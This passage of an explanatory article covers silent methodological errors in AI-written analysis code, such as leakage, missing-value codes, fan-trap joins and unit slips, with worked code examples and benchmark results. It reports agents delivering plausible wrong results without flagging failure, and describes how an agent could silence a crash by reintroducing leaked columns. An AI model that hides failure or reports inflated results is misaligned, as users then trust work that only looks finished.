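# Silent Methodological Errors in AI-Generated Data Analysis and Modelling Code

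## What a silent methodological error is

Data analysis code can run to completion, print a believable number and still be wrong because whoever wrote it assumed something false about the data. Analysts made such errors long before artificial intelligence. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write a lot of analysis code, and the same errors appear in it. An invented example shows how one works.

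A subscription company wants to know, on 1 March, which of its customers will cancel during the month. An analyst asks a language model for a program that predicts this from last year's records, a table with one row per customer. The program computes *features* from these records. These are the variables that the predictive model takes as input, such as how long the customer has subscribed, what they pay and how often they rang support. The *target* is the outcome to predict, in this case whether the customer cancelled. The program fits the predictive model on some of the rows, the *training set*, and scores it on the rest, the *test set*. Because the test rows played no part in the fitting, the score estimates how well the model will do on new cases.

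One of the features is "days since cancellation". The billing system fills that column when a customer leaves and leaves it blank otherwise, so in last year's records a filled cell means a cancelled subscription. The fitted model relies almost entirely on that column. The test rows come from the same records, so the test score is near perfect. On 1 March, no current customer has cancelled, so the column is blank in every row and the model predicts that everybody will stay.

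This is an example of *leakage*, which means building or choosing a model with information that would not be available when it makes real predictions. Other forms of leakage are subtler than a column that gives away the answer, but even that column produced no message of any kind. The lack of a message matters more when the code comes from an *agent*, a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises, with little or no human input between steps. An agent can use an error message to repair the code, but a test score of 0.99 makes the work look finished.

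### Four questions about a piece of code

It helps to pull apart four things that people mean when they ask whether code works:

- Does it parse, that is, can the computer read it as valid code at all?
- Does it finish?
- Does it do what its author intended?
- Does the result answer the question that somebody asked?

A crash shows only that code could not be parsed or could not finish running. Python will not start a script with a missing bracket, and it halts a script that refers to a column the table lacks. A clean run rules out those failures, but it doesn't show whether the code does what its author intended or answers the original question. Much of the research on model-written code is also limited to these failures. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), the largest analysis of its kind to date, covers 86,726 errors from seven models, all of which occurred when the code was compiled or run.

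Programmers check that code does what they intended with unit tests, small programs that compare a function's output with an answer written in advance. These tests can check whether the code answers the original question only if whoever wrote the answer understood that question. The subscription company's program would pass a unit test that checks whether it counts the days since cancellation correctly.

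Code can fail to answer the question either because it departs from the agent's stated plan or because the plan itself is wrong. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an example of each. In the first, an agent says it left out trial accounts, but the database query it ran includes them. In the second, a clinical analysis selects patients by visit date when it should have used diagnosis date, although the code may do exactly what the agent intended.

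Neither failure is rare. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited DS-STAR, a data analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent scored zero on 580 of 1,054 benchmark tasks, and in 405 of those runs it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The program merged the lists without a rule for matching their rows, so it paired every row in one list with every row in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. The 405 runs include various kinds of error, including fabricated data, so they show how common silence is but are weaker evidence of how often a false assumption lay behind it.

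Reports from working science match the results from artificial benchmarks. *Ascent* (2026) examined ten weeks of real use of an agent system for clinical data by 36 people. The mistakes that mattered all came from code that ran without an error message and returned plausible numbers, and people caught them by checking whether the results made epidemiological sense. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) found much the same in astrophysics with GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old and small model. When the prompt contained no background on the domain, the main failure was valid code that gave wrong results, ahead of crashes.

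### The definition and its neighbours

A *silent error* is a wrong result from code that finished without an exception (the signal that halts a program), a warning or any other sign of failure. A *methodological error* is a wrong assumption about the data, the model or the evaluation, as opposed to a mistake in syntax or in calling a library, a collection of ready-made functions. Put together:

A silent methodological error is a wrong result caused by a wrong assumption about the data, the model or the evaluation, in code that finishes without any sign of failure.

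In the cancellation example, the wrong result is the test score, which is meant to estimate performance on new customers but doesn't. The wrong assumption is that every column in last year's records would have been filled in by the day of the prediction.

Judging an analysis wrong requires a standard of comparison, usually a *reference analysis*, which is a checked analysis of the same data. Without one, an error may go unnoticed. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested freely downloadable models on survey data. The scripts from the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the reference exposed the errors. Researchers who build detectors for such errors also need a reference to calculate a detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real errors, and its *recall*, the share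 of real errors that it flags.

The closest existing term is "methodology bug". Samsonau (2026), which describes *scicode-lint*, a tool for finding these bugs, defines them as bugs that cause no crash and produce plausible but incorrect results. It distinguishes them from logic errors, security flaws and style violations. This category is somewhat wider than the definition above because it includes missing random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers a program draws, and without one a second run gives a slightly different answer. This makes the result hard to repeat, but not necessarily wrong.

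Several other kinds of failure are closely related to silent methodological errors. A crash is easy to notice because it produces an error message, which usually names a line. Many of the functions that language models make up also cause crashes. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines these hallucinations as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. Python generally halts when it reaches one.

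An ordinary logic bug is harder to distinguish from a methodological error, since it can be just as silent. The 25-row table is probably a logic bug, because the agent presumably meant to pair the rankings by position and the code did something else. A programmer can fix a logic bug by changing the code to match the plan, whereas fixing a methodological error requires changing the plan. This distinction is less clear in model-written code, because the plan may exist only as a comment or a sentence in a chat, and sometimes there is no plan at all.

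An invented fact in prose has no computation behind it. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, lists "result hallucination" among their failures and warns of reports whose conclusions have no support in the execution record. Rerunning the code exposes an invented figure because nothing in the code produces it. Rerunning the cancellation program doesn't expose its error, because the code produces the same near-perfect score again.

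A security flaw, finally, gives an attacker a way in. The numbers can be right all the while.

### Two hard cases from a spreadsheet

The definition is harder to apply when a choice is defensible but another analyst would reject it, or when an error is too small to change the conclusion. Both cases occur in one famous analysis from 2010, before language models wrote code.

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged −0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, compared with 2.8% to 4.1% at lower levels of debt. Politicians in several countries used the finding to argue for austerity. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce it from the public data. They asked for the working spreadsheet and found a formula that averaged rows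 30 to 44, although the data continued to row 49. The formula left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Strictly speaking, this was a silent logic bug, because the countries were omitted by accident and not because of an assumption about the data.

Herndon and colleagues also objected to the omission of some early post-war years for three countries, and to the weighting, which is the first hard case. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth within each country and then averaged the countries, so the United Kingdom's 19 years of high debt, at 2.4% growth, counted for as much as New Zealand's single year, at −7.6%. Herndon and colleagues gave each year equal weight instead and found average growth of 2.2%. But they granted that successive years in one country resemble each other, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one. Rogoff (2013) admitted the coding error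 but rejected the broader critique.

A methodological choice is an error when it depends on something false, not merely when a competent analyst would object to it. If Reinhart and Rogoff had described their figure as the average over all high-debt years, weighting by country would have made that description false. Otherwise, the two weighting methods answer slightly different questions, one about the typical country and the other about the typical year, and the honest course is to disclose the choice and show the result under the other method. Likewise, a mismatch with a reference analysis justifies a closer look but does not establish an error. In the survey-data test, the best model, Gemma 4 31B, took its ethnicity categories from earlier rounds of the survey, while the reference used broader ones from later rounds. Regressions on the model's data still gave the same coefficients as the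 reference.

The second hard case is about size. Herndon and colleagues recalculated growth in the high-debt group with each problem switched on alone and in combination:

| Problems included | Average growth, debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Country weighting only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and country weighting | 0.3% |
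| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying slip | −0.1% |

The spreadsheet error alone lowered average growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1.9%, which would hardly have affected a budget debate. Samsonau writes that the error inverted the paper's conclusion, but this breakdown does not support so strong a claim. The average collapsed because omitting the early years left New Zealand with only its one terrible year, and weighting by country then made that year a seventh of the average.

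It was still an error, because a reported number was wrong. How much it mattered can change when another part of the analysis changes. The faulty formula omitted Austria and Denmark, but this did not make the high-debt figure wrong, because neither country had years of debt above 90% in the period.

### Older than AI

Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, went beyond a single spreadsheet and measured the problem in industry. Oil companies use seismic software to turn echoes from underground into pictures of rock, and commercial secrecy had led competing firms to write their own versions of the same published algorithms. Between 1990 and 1994, Hatton and a collaborator ran identical data through nine of these packages, with a 46-page document fixing every setting, and compared the outputs at intermediate stages. The outputs agreed to six significant figures at first, but to only one by the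 stage at which a geologist starts to interpret the picture. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, estimated that disagreement grew by about 1% per 4,000 lines of code.

A single package gave results that agreed to four figures on different machines, so hardware did not cause the discrepancies. Several times Hatton reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, and each time they found a fault whose correction removed it. Some of the faults were off-by-one errors, in which a program reads the neighbouring entry in a list. The firms had quality systems and written testing policies, and the software was in daily commercial use.

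Published mathematics defined the algorithms in the main comparison, so most of the errors Hatton found there must have been logic bugs. But the packages also contained proprietary steps, where each firm could interpret the task differently, and there the disagreement was two to seven times worse. Hatton took this as a sign that differences in specification were adding to the coding errors. Data analysis looks more like those proprietary steps, because its specification is often one sentence in English.

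### What language models change

There is now far more code, and its users have read less of it. The best measurements of volume come from commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company that had set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests (batches of changes that programmers submit for inclusion) grew 3.1-fold, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reversals of accepted changes did not become more common, which is mildly reassuring, though a team can only reverse mistakes that somebody has noticed. *Comprehension Audits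 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public repositories for AI research and development, where humans usually reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

Even before AI tools, scientists who wrote their own analysis code seldom had it formally reviewed. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 researchers who program and found that the strongest predictor of how productive they felt with AI was the number of generated lines they typically accepted at once. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from the same survey, which ran in July and August 2025, when ChatGPT was most respondents' main tool. Asked how they had judged the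 AI's output, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 19.4% reading it, 2.8% a test suite and 2.0% a colleague. Each account is a recollection of a single episode. Some researchers may have read the code without mentioning it, so the true share who read it is probably higher than 19.4%.

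## Errors in turning raw data into variables

Raw tables rarely contain the variables an analysis needs. To build them, a program reads the files, identifies missing values, makes categories and units consistent, joins tables, and combines rows so that there is one per person or customer. Each step depends on facts that are usually found outside the table, in a codebook or in somebody's memory, such as what −9 stands for, whether income is weekly or yearly, and whether a customer can appear twice. A wrong guess about any of these can cause a silent error.

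### Missing values

Many datasets use an impossible value to mark a missing one. An instrument may log 9999.99 when its sensor fails, and a survey may store −1 when a question did not apply. Code that treats these values as data will include them in averages. Averaging temperatures of 14, 15 and 16 degrees with one 9999.99 gives about 2,511 degrees, which is obviously wrong. A few hundred −1s in a column that otherwise runs from 1 to 12 may lower the average only slightly, so the error is easy to miss.

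Even absurd codes like 9999.99 can go unnoticed when no one checks the intermediate numbers. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) reports tests of an agent system on 105 scientific data tasks, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and traces 18 failures to such codes being included in sums and averages. A cleaning step in the template used for every program removed them.

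A cleaning step has to cover every missing-value code, though, and one dataset can use several. The drilling records in *TADI* (2026) mark missing values with −999.99 in the daily reports, and with −999.25 and −9999 in another file format, so a filter for any one of these codes misses the other two. A filter can also delete real data. *Reading the Data Back* (2026) constructs a column of genuine counts with the values 0, 50 and 100. An automatic rule mistakes the 100 for a missing-value code and deletes it, leaving what looks like a yes/no variable. In such cases, it is safer to delete a value only when a codebook lists it as a missing-value code.

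Cells that are meant to be blank can also cause errors. One task in *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated company databases built at Google, is to calculate a bank's net deposits, excluding loan payments and interest. A column marks those two kinds of transaction and is blank for ordinary transfers. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing a blank with "loan" gives neither true nor false, and a filter keeps only rows where the result is true. The obvious filter, "type is not loan", therefore also removes ordinary transfers. The reference program avoids this by first converting blanks to empty text.

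### Categories and units

Long-running surveys change their answer options between waves (rounds of interviews). Suppose that code 3 means "rents from the council" in the first wave and "rents privately" in the fourth. A script that stacks the two columns produces a tidy housing variable in which 3 has both meanings. Merging categories carries a similar risk. Code that puts all tenants into one group is harmless in a study of home ownership, but in a study of council housing the same code removes the distinction the study depends on.

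Unit errors can also go unnoticed. *OptArgus* (2026), which catalogues errors in model-written optimisation code, describes a data centre that schedules its computing to save on electricity. The price is per kilowatt-hour, but the code multiplies it by power in kilowatts and omits the length of the time slot. At 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a server drawing 200 kilowatts for a quarter of an hour costs 50 yuan, but the code calculates 200. If every slot is that long, all electricity costs are four times too high and the cheapest schedule stays the same. But if the code also includes a penalty for late jobs, that penalty has only a quarter of its proper weight relative to electricity, and the program may return a schedule that isn't the best one.

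Unit conversion errors tend to make a value wrong by a large, round factor. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested a Mistral model on 1,000 questions involving unit conversion. The model got 301 wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. It answered directly instead of writing code, so the results show how it handles units but are weaker evidence about the programs it writes.

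A conversion can also be done twice or skipped when two parts of a program each make an assumption about whether the other does it. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read values off published physics plots. One plot showed the square of the quantity of interest. Sometimes both the model and the program that processed its output took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either way, the final value was wrong by about eight orders of magnitude, even though the model had read the plot correctly. The developers then had the model report the plotted values and name the quantity, let only the program do the conversion, and added a check that the values were of a plausible size for that quantity. The error on the same plot fell to about 10%.

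### Joins that multiply or drop rows

A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared column, the key. Take the subscription company again, and one customer who has placed two orders, worth £40 and £60, and opened three support tickets. Joining orders to tickets on the customer's number pairs every order with every ticket:

| Order | Order value | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A | £40 | 1 |
| A | £40 | 2 |
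| A | £40 | 3 |
| B | £60 | 1 |
| B | £60 | 2 |
| B | £60 | 3 |

The customer spent £100. Adding up the order column gives £300, because each order appears once per ticket, and counting rows gives six tickets when there were three. The join did exactly what joins do. The wrong assumption was that each order would still have one row afterwards, and in Python a single extra line exposes it:

```
joined = orders.merge(tickets, on="customer")
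print(len(orders), len(joined))   # 2 6
```

The average order is still £50, so a check on averages would have missed the problem. The join multiplies each customer's total by their number of tickets, so a feature labelled "total spending" partly measures how often people complain. It also drops customers without any tickets, because this kind of join keeps only rows with a match. The lost and added rows can cancel out and leave the row count unchanged, so it is worth also comparing the sum of order values before and after the join.

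Database engineers call this a fan trap. *Grain Theory* (2026) defines it through a table's grain, meaning what one row stands for. If the joined table has a finer grain than one of its source tables, rows from that source table repeat and every total computed from them is inflated. Anyone who knows the key and each table's grain can predict this without looking at the data. The fix is to total orders and tickets separately, to one row per customer, before joining them. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) warns of the same trap in queries that agents write, and of a variant involving tables that keep every past version of a record. Joining orders to such a table repeats each order once per version. Counts and sums are inflated together, but the final table still has the requested one row per customer.

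Joins lose data when keys that should match don't. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) demonstrates this in R with two three-row tables whose country columns have no value in common. Depending on the type of join, the result has six half-empty rows, three rows with one column entirely missing, or no rows. R prints no error or warning in any of these cases. Real keys differ in the same way. In the drilling records in *TADI*, well names appear in three formats, including "15_9_F_11_T2" and "NO 15/9-F-11 T2".

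An error in one step can also cause another in a later step. In another of Khurana's tasks, the files had no header row, so the program read the first row of measurements as column names. The next join then used the wrong key and returned 260 times as many rows as it should have. Python raised no exception, but an automatic check on row growth caught the problem while the code ran.

### How often models build the wrong variable

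The survey-data test in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, a University College London benchmark from July 2026, gives the most detailed count of such errors in survey work. It uses data from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already turned six waves of the data into a clean dataset, and a second researcher had reviewed their code. The benchmark splits that work into 20 tasks covering 102 variables. For each task, an agent received the raw files, the labels for every variable and code, and detailed instructions for deriving the result, then wrote and ran an R script. Eight open-weight (freely downloadable) models each attempted every task three times.

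In the cell-by-cell comparison with the researchers' version, a categorical variable passed if at least 95% of its cells matched, and a numerical one had to be practically identical. *Completeness* is the share of the 102 variables that a model produced at all. *Correctness* is the share of the produced variables that passed. The smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced nothing usable because it could not keep to the format in which the agent software expected its replies. The other seven scored as follows:

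| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Correctness, ignoring missing values | Correctness, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 86.2% | 94.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 99.3% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.0% | 79.3% | 89.0% | 63.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 97.1% | 76.4% | 90.9% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 98.0% | 75.3% | 93.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.7% | 62.9% | 79.8% | 51.4% |
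| Ministral 3 14B | 95.4% | 55.1% | 80.5% | 41.8% |

The models differ little in how many variables they produce, but widely in how many of those are correct. In an average run, Ministral produced about 97 of the 102 variables, and more than 40 of those were wrong, compared with about 14 for Gemma 4 31B. A missing column stops the next script, but a column with the right name and the wrong contents goes straight into the analysis. Someone who checks only that the expected columns exist would rate Ministral nearly as highly as Gemma.

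Missing values account for more than half of the shortfall at both ends of the table (third column of figures). Some of this shortfall comes from differences in labelling that need not affect results. For example, the researchers' version distinguishes people who refused a question from people to whom it did not apply, but a model can mix up the two groups without affecting an analysis that discards both. Errors do affect the analysis when a code for "missing" is treated as a real value.

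That happened with income at age 32. Ministral's script coded a group of people to whom the income question did not apply as 1 instead of −1. Only the minus sign would have excluded them from the analysis, so they were included as people with a real income. The benchmark's developers then used a simple regression to compare income at 32 between people who were in paid work at 19 and everybody else. In the researchers' data, the early workers earned £38.60 less (95% confidence interval −64.2 to −12.2). In Ministral's data, they earned £10.60 more, but the difference was no longer statistically detectable (95% confidence interval −14.8 to 36.0). The comparison of White and Black African respondents changed in the opposite way, from an uncertain gap of £54 to an apparently clear one of £165.

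Gemma's data reproduced the researchers' coefficients and confidence intervals in all six regressions, three with income as the outcome and three with body mass index. Gemma also completed 75% of the tasks with no failed variables, in one pass and without human help. Even Ministral's data gave the right answer in two of the three body mass index regressions and nearly the right one in the third, so a flawed dataset can still produce some correct results. But the six regressions are an easy test of Gemma, because they use only five variables and Gemma built all five correctly in each of its three runs. They don't show how its mistakes in other variables would have affected a result.

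Those mistakes were concentrated in certain variables. Every model built language and region correctly in every run, and sex, ethnicity and body mass index failed only once each in 21 attempts. No model completed housing tenure. The respondents' own education succeeded in 3 of 21 attempts, their occupational class in 5 and household income in 6. The developers attribute the difference to familiarity, because body mass index has one definition that appears throughout models' training text, whereas the housing categories are specific to this survey and a model can learn them only from the labels in its instructions. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain every result, however. The General Health Questionnaire is a standard mental health scale, but its task succeeded in only a third of attempts, perhaps because it combines several answers into one score. Tasks with longer instructions also failed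 more often (a correlation of −0.75), but most of them involve complicated variables, and 20 tasks are too few to separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

The last column of the table shows the results with short instructions, which named the variable and its categories but not how to derive them. This is closer to what a busy researcher would type. Gemma's correctness fell by 23 points, while its completeness fell by only about two. Some of these "errors" are reasonable choices that differ from the researchers', since the instructions didn't specify which convention to follow. Ignoring missing values raises Gemma's correctness to 76.5%, still well below its score with full instructions.

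### Stronger models

All of these models are small enough to run on a good desktop computer. Tests from the second half of 2026 used much stronger models, but on company data and general spreadsheets instead of surveys. The errors that remain seem to be mostly about definitions.

Even small models now do well when the definitions are public and a program can check the result. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested models that fit on one consumer graphics card on 15 tasks using transport and city data. The best configuration passed 98.7% of its attempts. The tasks had traps, such as timetables that list a 1 a.m. bus departure as 25:00, but that rule is part of a published standard. Much of the success came from letting models inspect the files, run their code and revise it. Compared with writing the answer in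 one go, this raised pass rates by 24 to 65 percentage points for all but the smallest Qwen models.

Company data is harder because the definitions are private. On the 256 tasks that Zhang and colleagues generated, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.6% correctly when it saw only column names and types. With access to the company's documents and files, it answered 88.8% correctly, or 94% after allowing for answers that were right but laid out differently. Since the model was the same, the 34-point difference comes largely from having to guess what the columns mean.

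Documents don't always make clear how a variable should be built. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulates a food delivery company with 235 tables, and 14 models were tested on it in September 2026. Opus 5.5 came first, solving 34.8% of the tasks. The tasks also cover forecasting and business decisions, so this score doesn't measure data preparation alone, but several of the failures were data preparation errors. One task required identifying which customers were members when they received an offer. Members whose card is declined lose their benefits after seven days, but their contract remains active in the records for weeks. Twenty-four failing runs took membership from the contract dates, and seven of those had every other figure right to within a few dollars. Only three models got membership right, by reconstructing it from the billing history and checking it against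 orders that had received a member's discount. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, also started from the contract dates, but began again after finding 1,057 orders by supposed members with no benefit applied.

Agents can give a table the right structure but fill it with wrong values. In a study by Tomitsuka and colleagues, 66.9% of the agent-built dashboard tables that had the required structure scored zero on their values. Models also seldom object when the data is contradictory. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, damaged tables so that a question no longer had an answer, then gave models a full point for declining or asking for clarification and half a point for a warning followed by a guess. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models tested, with 24% of the possible points. The eight together earned less than 1% when the damage was two conflicting values for one fact or the same heading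 on two different columns.

Low scores on such benchmarks call for some caution, because the people and programs that write answer keys make silent errors too. After *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected the faulty keys and scoring of an earlier test of data pipelines, the same agent with the same model scored 32.51%, up from 22.66%. Zhang and colleagues caught an error in an answer key before release. The task was to count the customers of a coffee chain who held Bronze status on 21 August. On 26 August the company had reassigned its tiers and overwritten the old ones, which survived only in a separate history table. Opus 5.5 counted the current tiers in all 12 of its runs and got 880, although in two runs it had come across the history table. The right answer was 826. The first draft of the answer key also gave 880, and the team found the mistake only because the simulator had logged every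 change to the data.

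## Leakage of the answer into features and tests

The coffee chain's tier column contained values from 26 August, so a count for 21 August came out wrong. The same column could make a predictive model look too accurate. Suppose the chain moves customers who buy more to higher tiers, and an analyst builds a model to predict on 21 August who will buy a coffee in the following week. The 26 August tiers partly reflect that week's purchases. The model would score well on past data because one of its features contained part of the answer, and it would do worse on future weeks.

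### When a feature is legitimate

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) describes leakage as the introduction of information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. A feature is legitimate if its value can be determined from information available at the time of prediction. An analyst can check a feature by picking a row and finding out when that value was created. In a model that predicts cancellations, "days since cancellation" fails this check because the billing system writes it after the customer cancels.

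Whether a column leaks the answer depends on what the model is for. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included the use of blood pressure drugs. A doctor seeing a new patient would not have that information, and would hardly need the prediction for a patient who already takes the drugs. The same column could be legitimate in a model that predicts strokes. Kapoor and Narayanan divide most other kinds of leakage into subtypes but not this one, because judging it requires knowledge of the field and the judgment varies from problem to problem.

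The rule also covers test labels, because a test set stands in for future cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Test labels should not influence anything the program computes or chooses before the final score, such as an average, a set of columns or one of two models. Kaufman and colleagues recommend a "learn-predict separation" for this reason. A program that uses only legitimate columns can still report an inflated score if test labels influence these earlier steps.

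### Proxies for the target

A proxy is a column that gives away the target under another name. Code lets proxies in when it uses every column it finds:

```
# wrong: everything except the target becomes a feature
X = customers.drop(columns="cancelled")

# right: only columns that somebody has checked
X = customers[["months_subscribed", "monthly_fee", "support_calls"]]
```

The second version is right only if somebody has checked. Some customers cancel by phone, so if `support_calls` covers the whole of last year, it includes their cancellation calls. The column is then a weak proxy for cancellation, though this isn't obvious from its name. The count has to stop on the prediction date.

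In Bike Sharing Demand, a dataset from the competition site Kaggle, the target is the number of bicycles rented in an hour. Two other columns give the numbers rented by casual and by registered riders, which add up to the target in every row. Together they are a perfect proxy, because a linear model can predict the target exactly by adding them. Nobody knows either number before the hour is over, so a model that depends on them can't forecast demand.

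Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *AssistedDS*, gave this dataset to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, all of them old models by now, along with notebooks by Kaggle users. The models often followed a notebook's instruction to drop the two columns, but in 107 cases they dropped them from the training data only. The library then refused to predict, because the test data had columns that the fitted model had never met. This one mistake accounted for 47.5% of all failures on the dataset. Keeping the columns in both tables would have run:

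```
# crashes: the test table still has both columns
model.fit(train.drop(columns=["count", "casual", "registered"]), train["count"])
model.predict(test)

# runs, with a near-perfect score: both tables keep them
model.fit(train.drop(columns="count"), train["count"])
model.predict(test)

# right: neither table keeps them
model.fit(train.drop(columns=["count", "casual", "registered"]), train["count"])
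model.predict(test.drop(columns=["casual", "registered"]))
```

The script that crashes is closer to correct than the one that runs. On the Kaggle tasks, Luo and colleagues recorded whether a script produced a valid prediction file and which notebooks it followed, but reported no accuracy, so a script that kept both columns would have counted as a success. An agent that reads the error message could correctly drop the columns from the test data, or it could put them back into the training data, which would stop the crash but introduce a silent error.

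### Future values in a rolling window

Forecasts often use recent averages as features. Suppose the subscription company wants to predict each morning how many support calls will arrive that day, using the average of the last seven days:

```
# wrong: the window includes the day to be predicted
df["avg7"] = df["calls"].rolling(7).mean()

# right: shift by one day first, so the window ends yesterday
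df["avg7"] = df["calls"].shift(1).rolling(7).mean()
```

In the wrong version, the answer is one of the seven values in the average. If the features also include the calls on each of the previous six days, the model can recover the answer exactly by multiplying the average by seven and subtracting those six values. The size of the shift depends on how far ahead the company needs the forecast. If it plans staffing a week ahead, the last known day is seven days before the target, so the code needs `shift(7)`. A one-day shift would then leak too, although it looks safe.

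*ML2B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of 35 Kaggle competitions, reproduces a GPT-4.1-mini script with this kind of mistake. The task is to predict the air pressure in a patient's airway at each step of a breath from the ventilator's settings. The script used the pressure at the previous two steps as features. The code shifted the pressure values correctly, but the pressure has to be predicted for the whole breath, so none of those earlier values is known.

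The script crashed because the table it had to predict from had no pressure column. The script included code to fill the missing column with zeros, but that code came after the line that failed. If it had come before, the script would have run, and a model trained on real earlier pressures would have received zeros instead. Its final score would probably have been poor, since the benchmark withheld the answers. But if the agent had tested the model on part of its own training data, where the pressures were present, the score would have looked excellent.

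### Preprocessing before the split

Many models work better when every column has a similar scale, so programs often subtract a column's mean and divide by its spread. Textbooks warn against doing this before the split:

```
# wrong: means and spreads come from all rows
X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)
X_train, X_test = train_test_split(X)

# right: they come from the training rows
X_train, X_test = train_test_split(X)
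scaler = StandardScaler().fit(X_train)
X_train, X_test = scaler.transform(X_train), scaler.transform(X_test)
```

Scaling the data before splitting it leaks very little information from the test rows into the training data, because scaling uses no labels and, with a thousand rows, no single row moves the mean much. The same ordering mistake is far more serious when the preprocessing step uses the labels, as target encoding does.

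Target encoding turns a category into a number. It replaces each city, for instance, with the share of customers there who cancelled:

```
# wrong: each city's rate includes the labels of test rows
df["city_rate"] = df.groupby("city")["cancelled"].transform("mean")
train, test = train_test_split(df)

# right: test rows get rates from the training rows
train, test = train_test_split(df)
rates = train.groupby("city")["cancelled"].mean()
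test["city_rate"] = test["city"].map(rates).fillna(train["cancelled"].mean())
```

Pure noise shows how much the wrong version can distort. Let every label be a coin flip, 0 or 1, and let every category have exactly two rows. No feature can predict a coin flip, so the true accuracy of any model is 50%. Now compute the category means on all rows before the split. The two labels in a category can fall in three ways:

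| Labels in the category | Probability | Category mean | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Both 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |

A mean of 0 guarantees that a row's label is 0, and a mean of 1 guarantees that it is 1. A mean of 0.5 carries no information, and whatever the model predicts for such a category will be right for one of its two rows. The expected accuracy is therefore

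1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The feature alone yields 75% accuracy on unpredictable labels. The pattern the model learns from the training rows also holds in the test rows, because each test row's own label makes up half of its category mean. If the means come from training rows only, a test row's label isn't included in its own feature, and accuracy falls back to 50%.

The effect depends on the number of rows per category. With one row each, as in a column of customer numbers, each category's mean is that row's own label, and the accuracy is 100%. With ten rows each it is about 62%, and with a hundred about 54%. The excess over 50% shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the category size, so the danger is greatest in columns with many rare values, such as postcodes.

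The correct version above still has a weakness if it also maps those rates onto the training rows, because each row's label then contributes to its own feature. The test score remains valid, but the model relies too heavily on the feature, which is more predictive in training than on new data. The usual remedy is to split the training rows into parts and compute the rates for each part from the rows in the others.

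### The same rows or people on both sides

A test row measures performance on new cases only if the training set doesn't contain a copy of it. Copies can arise long before the split. The join of orders and tickets described earlier turns one order into three rows, and a random split afterwards will often put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Oversampling creates copies deliberately. When only 2% of customers cancel, some analysts repeat those customers' rows to give them more weight in training. This doesn't compromise the test if they repeat only training rows, but if they do it before the split, the model may be tested on rows it was trained on.

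Rows can also be related without being identical. Two scans of one patient share anatomy, scanner and hospital, so a model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. The split then has to go by patient:

```
# wrong: scans of one patient land on both sides
train, test = train_test_split(scans)

# right: all scans of a patient go to the same side
split = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1).split(scans, groups=scans["patient"])
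train_rows, test_rows = next(split)
```

Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but had images of the same patients in its training and test sets. They don't treat every such overlap as leakage. If the scientific claim is about patients whose earlier images the model was trained on, the test set should have the same overlap, and splitting by patient would understate the model's performance. As with blood pressure drugs, a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether there is leakage.

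### Time-ordered and purged cross-validation

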